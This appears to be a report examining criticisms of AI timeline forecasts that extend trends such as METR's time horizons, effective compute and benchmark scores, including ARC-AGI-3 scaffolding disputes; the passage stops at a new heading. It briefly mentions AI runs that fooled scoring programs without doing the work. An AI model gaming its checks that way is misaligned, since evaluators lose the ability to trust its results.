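# Criticisms of AI Timeline Forecasts Based on Trend Extrapolation

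## How an AI timeline is built from a trend

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Some forecasters predict a fairly narrow event, such as an AI that can take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Others predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do, or of "transformative" AI, which would change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

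*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, sorts methods of forecasting AI timelines into expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and direct extrapolation of measured trends. The forecast date depends heavily on the method. In early 2026 the computing-power models and prediction markets centred on the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, had a median of 2047.

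In both the computing-power models and the direct extrapolations, a forecaster measures something that has grown steadily, extends the trend, and finds the date when it passes a level that represents the AI in question. An advantage of this method is that it starts from data other people can check. But it also assumes continuity, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and forecasters cannot use a fitted line to predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

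### What forecasters measure

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Forecasters often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

More compute is not the only source of better AI. Researchers also find methods that reach the same result with less of it, and this is algorithmic progress. To put both on one scale, forecasters speak of effective compute: physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some reference date. If methods improve tenfold between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP of the 2020 kind. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, splits the quantity into three factors:

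`effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent`

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, and a forecaster can project each one separately. The definition depends on a large assumption, which Davidson states openly, that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020 and that every later idea only lowers that amount.

Effective compute is an input. Researchers measure the output with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems. Percentage scores become less useful for comparing systems as they approach 100%, a problem called saturation. On MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. By 2024, several models had passed 86%, close to the human experts' score of roughly 90%, and the test barely distinguished the best models.

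METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, proposed a measure with no maximum score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled humans on a set of mostly software tasks, then recorded which tasks AI systems could do. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the system has a 50% chance of success. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for its o3 model in 2025.

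METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are. The name can be misread to mean that the AI can work unattended for two hours, but AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

### From the trend to a date

Nearly all the forecasts in this family go through the same five steps.

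1. Pick a quantity with a track record, such as effective compute or the time horizon.
2. Fit a curve to its past growth. The usual choice is an exponential, which has a constant doubling time. For the time horizon from 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months.
3. Pick an arrival threshold, the level of the quantity that will count as the arrival of the AI in question. Kwa and colleagues took 167 hours, one month of human work.
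4. Solve for the date on which the extended curve reaches the threshold.
5. Attach an interval to that date.

The data constrain the second step fairly well and the third hardly at all, and the forecasters know this. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, starts by extending METR's graph exponentially and then making "a guess" about which horizon corresponds to the event of interest.

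For an exponential trend, the fourth step takes one line:

`time to arrival = D × log2(H*/H0)`

Here D is the doubling time, H0 the starting level and H* the threshold. After t months the quantity is H0 × 2^(t/D), and setting this equal to H* and solving for t gives the formula. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from H0 to H*.

In December 2025 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Going from 5 hours to 167 hours is a 33-fold increase, or about 5.1 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about 35 months, in late 2028; at four months per doubling, it would take about 20 months, until the summer of 2027. Both dates are counted from the date of the measurement, so a forecaster who repeats the calculation later needs a new H0. This has become harder to get because METR has warned since May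 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The doubling time and the threshold affect the forecast date differently. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a doubling time that is 20% too long makes the wait 20% too long. But the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so doubling the threshold adds only one doubling time. A tenfold higher threshold adds 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster. People who agree that growth stays exponential can therefore disagree widely about how capable an AI has to be and still name dates only a year or two apart.

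In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), for example, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the threshold from a horizon of three years to one year (at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%). By the formula alone, the lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and the shorter doubling time cuts the remaining wait by 27%. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of other new evidence.

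The same arithmetic can be applied to measures other than time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) apply it to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI help than without it. They extrapolate uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means no speedup. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which together give May 2028. The AI Futures Project also tried the revenue of frontier AI companies, which was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group concedes that there is something silly about this, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Davidson's simplest calculation has the same form,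 with a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute closing at half an order of magnitude per year.

| Quantity | Start | Threshold | Doublings | Doubling time | Time to cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon, slower trend | 5 hours | 167 hours | 5.1 | 7 months | 35 months |
| Time horizon, faster trend | 5 hours | 167 hours | 5.1 | 4 months | 20 months |
| Coding uplift minus one | 1 | 19 | 4.2 | 5 months | 21 months |
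| Frontier AI company revenue | $20 billion | $100 trillion | 12.3 | 5.9 months | 6 years |
| Effective compute | 1 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 7.2 months | 8 years |

The thresholds in the table stand for different events, so the rows are not rival answers to one question.

More elaborate models drop the assumption of a constant doubling time. Growth in compute may slow as chips, power or money run short. AI may speed up AI research. Each doubling may also be easier than the last and so take less time, which would make the growth superexponential. To include all of these effects, a modeller has to simulate the path year by year, but the forecast date is still the point at which a rising quantity crosses a chosen level. Modellers usually run the simulation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and report the spread of the resulting dates.

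### The forecasts that recur

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report was the landmark timeline forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain as the main yardstick, then projected algorithmic progress, compute prices and spending to find when a developer could afford it. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the report's probabilities of transformative AI as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

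Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept Cotra's estimates of the compute that AGI would need and added a feedback loop in which effective compute grows faster as AI automates more work, including research on software and chips. Its main output is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) to AI that could automate all of them. The simple calculation in the table gives eight years, and the full simulation gives a median of about three. The model also moved the median year for AGI from 2053, the estimate in Biological Anchors, to 2043.

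METR's 2025 time-horizon trend is the simplest of the set. Kwa and colleagues used it to forecast when an AI would reach a one-month time horizon on software tasks. Assuming the horizon kept doubling every seven months, they got a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date would be around 2027.

The AI 2027 timelines model came out in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence. It extrapolated the time horizon toward a "superhuman coder", with rough allowances for superexponential growth and for AI's help with research, and its median settings gave 2027 to 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had a later personal median of 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

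The AI Futures Model replaced it in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, then simulated when developers would have that much. Its median forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the previous model's, a change the group attributed more to better modelling of research automation than to new data.

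In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. By August the model also used coding uplift and revenue, and the three forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The AI Futures Project said at the time that its dates assume development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

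Then, in November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then below 4%. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. The group's forecasts had moved substantially both later and earlier within nineteen months.

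### Three kinds of criticism

Critics of these forecasts make three different sorts of complaint, and it helps to keep them apart, because each has a different remedy.

One kind of error is a wrong input, where the calculation is sound but a number in it is inaccurate. Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is a clear example, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the gap between Biological Anchors and later forecasts to it. Once someone finds such an error, it is easy to correct the number and rerun the model to see how far the date moves.

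A wrong structure is harder to deal with, since changing the inputs can't fix it. The curve may bend, or new ideas may do something that no amount of compute could have done with older methods. Structural disputes can also look like disputes about an ordinary input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an 8-parameter alternative to the 33-parameter AI Futures Model, partly because of one setting in the larger model. That setting governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and it alone could shift the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Although the setting is a number, choosing its value means choosing between two theories of how AI improves, and the existing data do little to settle which is right.

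The third complaint is that a forecaster, or more often a reader, claims more than the method supports. Kwa and colleagues stress that they forecast a one-month horizon on software tasks, not an AGI that can do a month of any expert's work. Reporting the first as the second is a mistake, even if both arrive in the same year. Forecasters can also claim too much precision. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that Biological Anchors treated core quantities as fixed values, which made its spread of dates too narrow. A complaint of this kind may not change the central date.

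Any of the three, such as a bad input or the wrong curve, can make a forecast too early or too late.

The following sections take the steps of the calculation in order. They start with measurement, covering how METR arrives at a time horizon and then what happens when forecasters extrapolate benchmark scores or indices that combine them. They then cover the arrival threshold, the choice of curve and of the period of data used to fit it, the projected growth of compute and algorithms, the effect of AI on AI research, and the reported interval. The report then examines the record of earlier forecasts, which tests all of these steps together, and discusses what a fair audit would examine.

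## How a time horizon is estimated, and how firm the estimate is

A time-horizon forecast starts from a measurement of the best current system. If METR puts that system's horizon at half its true value, the forecast date will be one doubling time too late, or four to seven months at the growth rates forecasters use. An error that affects weak and strong systems differently distorts the forecast more, because it also changes the estimated doubling time.

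### From timed tasks to one number

The task suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six take a person between a second and about a minute. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of harder machine-learning research problems. No task is longer than 30 hours. A program scores every attempt, so each task needs a clear condition for success.

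METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years' relevant experience on average and get the same instructions as the AI systems. A typical task gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. For 29% of the tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate because nobody tried them or too few people succeeded.

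Each AI system attempts each task six to eight times inside a scaffold, the software that lets a language model run commands and work through many steps. METR staff look for runs that fooled the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them. This leaves a record of passes and failures, to which METR fits a curve:

`P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)`

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the formula gives a probability of one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

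`80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)`

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1, and about a tenth if the slope is 0.6.

METR picks the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated ones. METR uses the system's release date only afterwards, to place the system on the chart.

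A 50% horizon is an average over tasks and does not mean the system has an even chance at each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passes about a third, always fails about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Something other than length also affects how hard a task is for an AI, and the formula used to estimate the horizon leaves it out.

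### Errors in the human times

The formula also treats each human time as exact. Alexander Barry (2026) estimated the error in these times in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR. He compared the times of people who had finished the same task, and compared experts' estimates with real timings where METR had both. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of Barry's best estimate of the task's true length, and about 80% of the experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that METR lists at six hours could really take two.

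Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam include more than their share of lucky guessers. A system that solves these tasks gets credit for longer work than it has done, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest systems.

Barry tried two corrections. Capping the listed times at eight hours cut the horizons of recent systems by 10–15%. The other, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds more random error to the human times, measures how much the horizon rises, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. SIMEX reduced the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the top system at the time, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference for systems older than Claude Opus 4.5. Barry warns against relying on the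 corrected figure for Opus 4.6. When Barry added about as much error as the data probably already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

Other timing choices can make the human times longer or shorter. Thomas Kwa (2026), a main author of the original paper, lists several in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR. Using ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer, while timing the best engineers at AI companies would make them shorter. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long professional work takes, because its contractors start each task unfamiliar with the project, like new hires, and someone who already knew it would be quicker.

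METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But a person who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, counted those attempts, which raised AI systems' estimated horizons by 28–47%. This increase is about as large as the reduction from Barry's noise correction, so the noise alone is not enough reason to conclude that the published horizons are too long.

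### The shape of the curve

METR also made a mistake in fitting the curve, which it corrected on 3 March 2026. The fitting program included a regularization term, a penalty on large values of β. Such penalties are meant to keep a model from fitting noise in the data, but this one made every curve too shallow. That lowered the 50% horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones, which slightly exaggerated the growth between them. The correction cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20%, which shifts a forecast date by one to two months.

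Even without the penalty, the fit for a strong system depends surprisingly heavily on very easy tasks. In maximum likelihood fitting, each result adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure given a probability of one in a thousand therefore adds ten times as much loss as a failure given a probability of one in two. AI systems do occasionally fail trivial tasks. A steep curve makes those failures nearly impossible, so the fitting procedure selects a shallower curve, which for a strong system crosses 50% at a longer task length.

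Barry showed how large this effect can be by editing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited record is strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon rose, as expected, nearly doubling to over two hours. Among the systems Barry checked, only Opus 4.6 was affected this badly. It was the closest to the end of the suite, where few long tasks remain to constrain the other side of the curve.

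Barry then tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One assumes a failure rate of at least 0.5% on even the easiest task, another gives every AI system the same slope, and several smooth the raw success rates instead of fitting a formula. For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by as much as 35% and raised the 80% horizon by as much as 100%. Forecasters who set their threshold at 80% success are therefore using the less certain of the two estimates, and METR's curve probably puts it too low.

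Barry tested which curve predicts best by removing one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking its predictions for the missing family. The version with a common slope for all systems did best. Apparently a single system's results contain too little information to estimate its slope well, so fitting a separate slope for each system adds more error than it removes.

### A handful of tasks

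Barry nevertheless thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so AI companies might have trained on them. When Barry dropped the public tasks, most systems' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5–10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The RE-Bench tasks account for nearly all of that drop. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its runs, compared with 0–50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems. Barry thinks the skill is probably real. Even if so, a handful of the 228 tasks adds nearly five hours to a 12-hour horizon.

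The original suite of 170 tasks had even fewer long tasks. Only 14 took people between one and four hours, and the leading systems' time horizons moved through that range during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system when METR introduced the method, passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them hacking contests, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

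Thin coverage also makes the result easy to influence. HCAST's documentation describes what each task is about, so a developer could train a model on similar problems and add hours to its estimated time horizon with one or two extra successes. This could happen even if no one were trying to raise the estimate, because AI companies want their models to be good at programming and machine learning. Kwa accepts part of this criticism. Any task that a program can score can also be used for training, so it is hard to write scorable tasks that don't overstate how well AI does on real work.

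In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite with the current one. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old intervals but still changed considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong systems more precise. But METR has human timings for only five of those 31 tasks. The lengths of the rest are estimated, and the horizons of the leading systems now fall in this range.

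*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR computes this interval by repeatedly redrawing tasks and attempts at random from its own data. The table applies the time-to-arrival formula to that interval and to Barry's alternatives. Each row shows how far the forecast date moves if the forecaster starts from that row's value instead of 12 hours and changes nothing else.

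| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Shift at 4 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest reasonable alternative curve | about 8 hours | 2 months later | 4 months later |
| SIMEX noise correction | 7 h 38 min | 3 months later | 5 months later |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3 months later | 5 months later |
| Noise correction and private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 5 months later | 8 months later |
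| Bottom of METR's interval | 5.3 hours | 5 months later | 8 months later |
| Top of METR's interval | 66 hours | 10 months earlier | 17 months earlier |

Barry concludes that reasonable alternatives mostly lower the recent estimates but leave them inside the published intervals. That is correct, but it is weak support for the estimates when the interval spans a factor of twelve. Combining the noise correction with the private tasks lowers the estimate to the bottom of the interval, and making the same two changes with one of Barry's other curves gives 5 hours 9 minutes, just below it. Using the top of the interval instead would bring the forecast forward by about twice as much as the largest of these corrections would delay it.

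### Is the doubling time any firmer?

Kwa defends the slope of the trend, but not the precision of the individual estimates. METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and Kwa admits having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The tasks range over a factor of about 10,000 in length, so an error of a factor of two or three in any one estimate barely changes the trend line. For example, the slope would be about the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

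The LessWrong reanalysis supports this. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%. ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people, which would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Changing the tasks had a bigger effect. The January revision left METR's doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, but it shortened the doubling time for systems released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A forecaster who extended the recent trend from a time horizon of five hours to one of 167 hours would have predicted a date nearly six months earlier because METR had changed its test. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so follow a slightly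 different trend.

Errors that grow with task length are harder to rule out. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR has no timings for most of its longest tasks. If experts consistently overestimate or underestimate how long such tasks take, then METR has misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that better engineers tend to get the harder tasks. The times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the others, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. METR's public data isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

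Some critics think none of these repairs can fix the problems. In January 2026 Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is too poorly designed to serve as a bellwether of AI progress, and concluded that the graph cannot be saved. A reader replied on Transformer, which had published an edited version of the essay, that the graph plainly contains some information and that critics would do better to predict where its results won't generalize. The reader has the stronger argument about the slope. Witkin's verdict is easier to defend as a criticism of people who treat a single system's horizon as a precise fact, and Kwa would agree with much of that criticism.

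### Equal multiples, unequal gains

Even perfect timings would leave a question about the scale itself. METR's chart gives a jump from 3 to 30 minutes the same height as a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Whether they represent equal progress depends on how human time relates to difficulty for an AI. METR's formula assumes the simplest possible relationship, which is easiest to see in terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

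`log-odds of success = α − β × log2(t)`

Here α is the AI system's ability. Each doubling of the time a human needs for a task lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, β, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their simpler model replaces log2(t) with a spline, a smooth curve whose shape they estimate from the data. All 26 systems share the same spline, which can never fall as tasks get longer.

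Their fuller model borrows from item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. It gives each task a difficulty that depends partly on how long the task takes humans, partly on the task's family and partly on the task alone. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs on the same task to agree. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. Running an AI eight times on the same task therefore yields much less information than running it once on each of eight different tasks, so METR can't make up for a shortage of long tasks by repeating the ones it has.

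To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, and on every score both new models beat the common-slope curve that had done best in Barry's tests. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the new models comes mainly from pooling the systems.

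The improvement comes from the shape of the spline. It is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, and elsewhere it is close to METR's straight line. A system therefore needs far less extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For some GPT-4-era systems, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. But for the strongest systems, all the statistical models give nearly the same estimates, so a forecast that starts from a recent horizon begins at almost the same point whichever one is used.

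Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. None of the models uses release dates, so the choice of curve cannot have produced the steady rise on the chart. They also found that, on the same scale, METR's published horizons match their estimates of AI ability almost perfectly, and better than their own recalculated horizons do. METR's chart may track rising ability well but label it somewhat misleadingly in minutes and hours.

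This complicates forecasts because forecasters state their thresholds in hours. A threshold of 167 hours is well beyond the longest task in the suite, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight-line relationship to continue there. If the spline flattens again above 30 hours, steadily improving AI systems would pass 167 hours sooner than the trend suggests, and if it steepens, they would pass it later. Forecasters cannot tell from METR's existing data which to expect.

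Their tests also assume that METR's tasks represent the work people care about and that the time humans take means the same thing from task to task. METR itself found that this time is a poor predictor of AI success on some other kinds of work, such as understanding video.

### Beyond 16 hours

The 16-hour warning dates from 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. To estimate a 50% horizon well, METR needs tasks that the system passes about half the time, along with longer ones that it mostly fails. For strong systems, METR has been running out of both. Cotra, who now works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures on long tasks, METR can show that a system's horizon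 is long but has little basis for saying how long. By August METR still had not published horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because people have to build each one and then spend days completing it. It is also unclear what a very long task should look like. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa points out that a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. No task in the suite includes a conversation with a human, so the data give no reason to prefer either reading.

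Cotra doubts that the measure still makes sense at such lengths. Debugging one failing test can't usefully be split among several people, but a month-long software project can be, and a year-long project nearly always should be. If large projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. A forecast that requires a time horizon of a year or more would then give too late a date. Cotra expects this to work only in part, because splitting up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months.

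METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that skills that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes an updated chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, on which some abilities are still growing exponentially. The longer tasks address the most obvious gap in the old suite, but their lengths are again partly estimated.

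METR also tested AI systems on research work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

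## Extrapolating benchmark scores and combined indices

The time horizon has no upper limit, but most benchmark scores stop at 100%. The best scores on a benchmark therefore tend to follow an S-shape over time, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again near the top. The standard formula for such a path is the logistic curve:

`score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))`

L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and m is the date of the midpoint, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. To predict when AI will saturate the benchmark, a forecaster has to estimate all three from the scores so far.

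Early scores don't contain enough information for that. Long before the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula reduces to:

`score ≈ (L × e^(−km)) × e^(kt)`

The ceiling and the midpoint now appear only in the product in brackets. A high ceiling with a late midpoint gives the same early scores as a low ceiling with an early midpoint, so forecasters can estimate the growth rate from those scores but not the ceiling. The two curves below both start at 0.5% and at first double about every two months.

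| Month | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| 12 | 24% | 18% |
| 18 | 72% | 35% |
| 24 | 95% | 39% |

After six months the curves differ by 0.2 percentage points, which is too little for a 1,000-question test to detect. Yet a forecaster using one curve would predict a score of 50% in month 15, while a forecaster using the other would predict that the score never reaches 50%.

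The assumption that a benchmark's ceiling is 100% can be wrong. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that errors in a benchmark can keep the best possible score below 100%. They also note that guessing alone scores 25% on a four-option test.

Scores near 0% or 100% are also poor measures of ability. With a ceiling of 100%, fitting a logistic curve amounts to fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the score. A rise from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by 0.04, while a rise from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, changes them by 0.70. A one-point error near 0% or 100% can therefore distort the fit about 17 times as much as one near 50%.

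### The case of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each item is a small video game without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The best AI systems scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at release, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The scoring makes early progress hard to see. For each level an AI completes, the foundation divides a human player's number of moves by the AI's and squares the result. It also stops a run once the AI has used five times as many moves as the human. A system that solved every level just inside that limit would score about 4%, and a fivefold gain in efficiency would then raise its score to 100%.

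Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 set a new record of 1.5% around the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the 1.5% record and the 0.5% record from about two months earlier, would have taken eight or nine months to reach 62.7%. A straight line through the same two records would have taken roughly 16 years to reach 100%.

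In June a forecaster could have said that AI systems were still much less efficient than people at these games and that the scores showed no sign of a ceiling, but the scores were not enough to predict a date. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, did better with an informed guess of about a year, but that was also too long. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet found progress twice as fast as expected and moved an AGI forecast earlier.

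Whether AI has saturated the test depends on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. An alternative, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in ARC Prize's *Results* for November, but only with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*.

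There are reasonable arguments for both setups. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes tripling the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by letting it retain its reasoning and compress its history. Those settings are general and include no special knowledge of the games. But the foundation had seen custom software produce misleading scores. One hand-built program raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

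A forecaster can use either setup but can't switch between them partway through a trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that a widely shared comparison made this switch, comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter. The rise on the standard setup alone was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The adapter results also show how little can be learned from scores near 100%. At four levels of reasoning effort, from medium to maximum, GPT-6 Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, and the maximum level did not give the best score. That 1.5-point spread is 2.8 in log-odds, almost as large as the gap of 3.0 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup. On a curve fitted to such scores, a change in reasoning effort would look like almost as much progress as a new generation of AI.

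### Selection, leaks and averages

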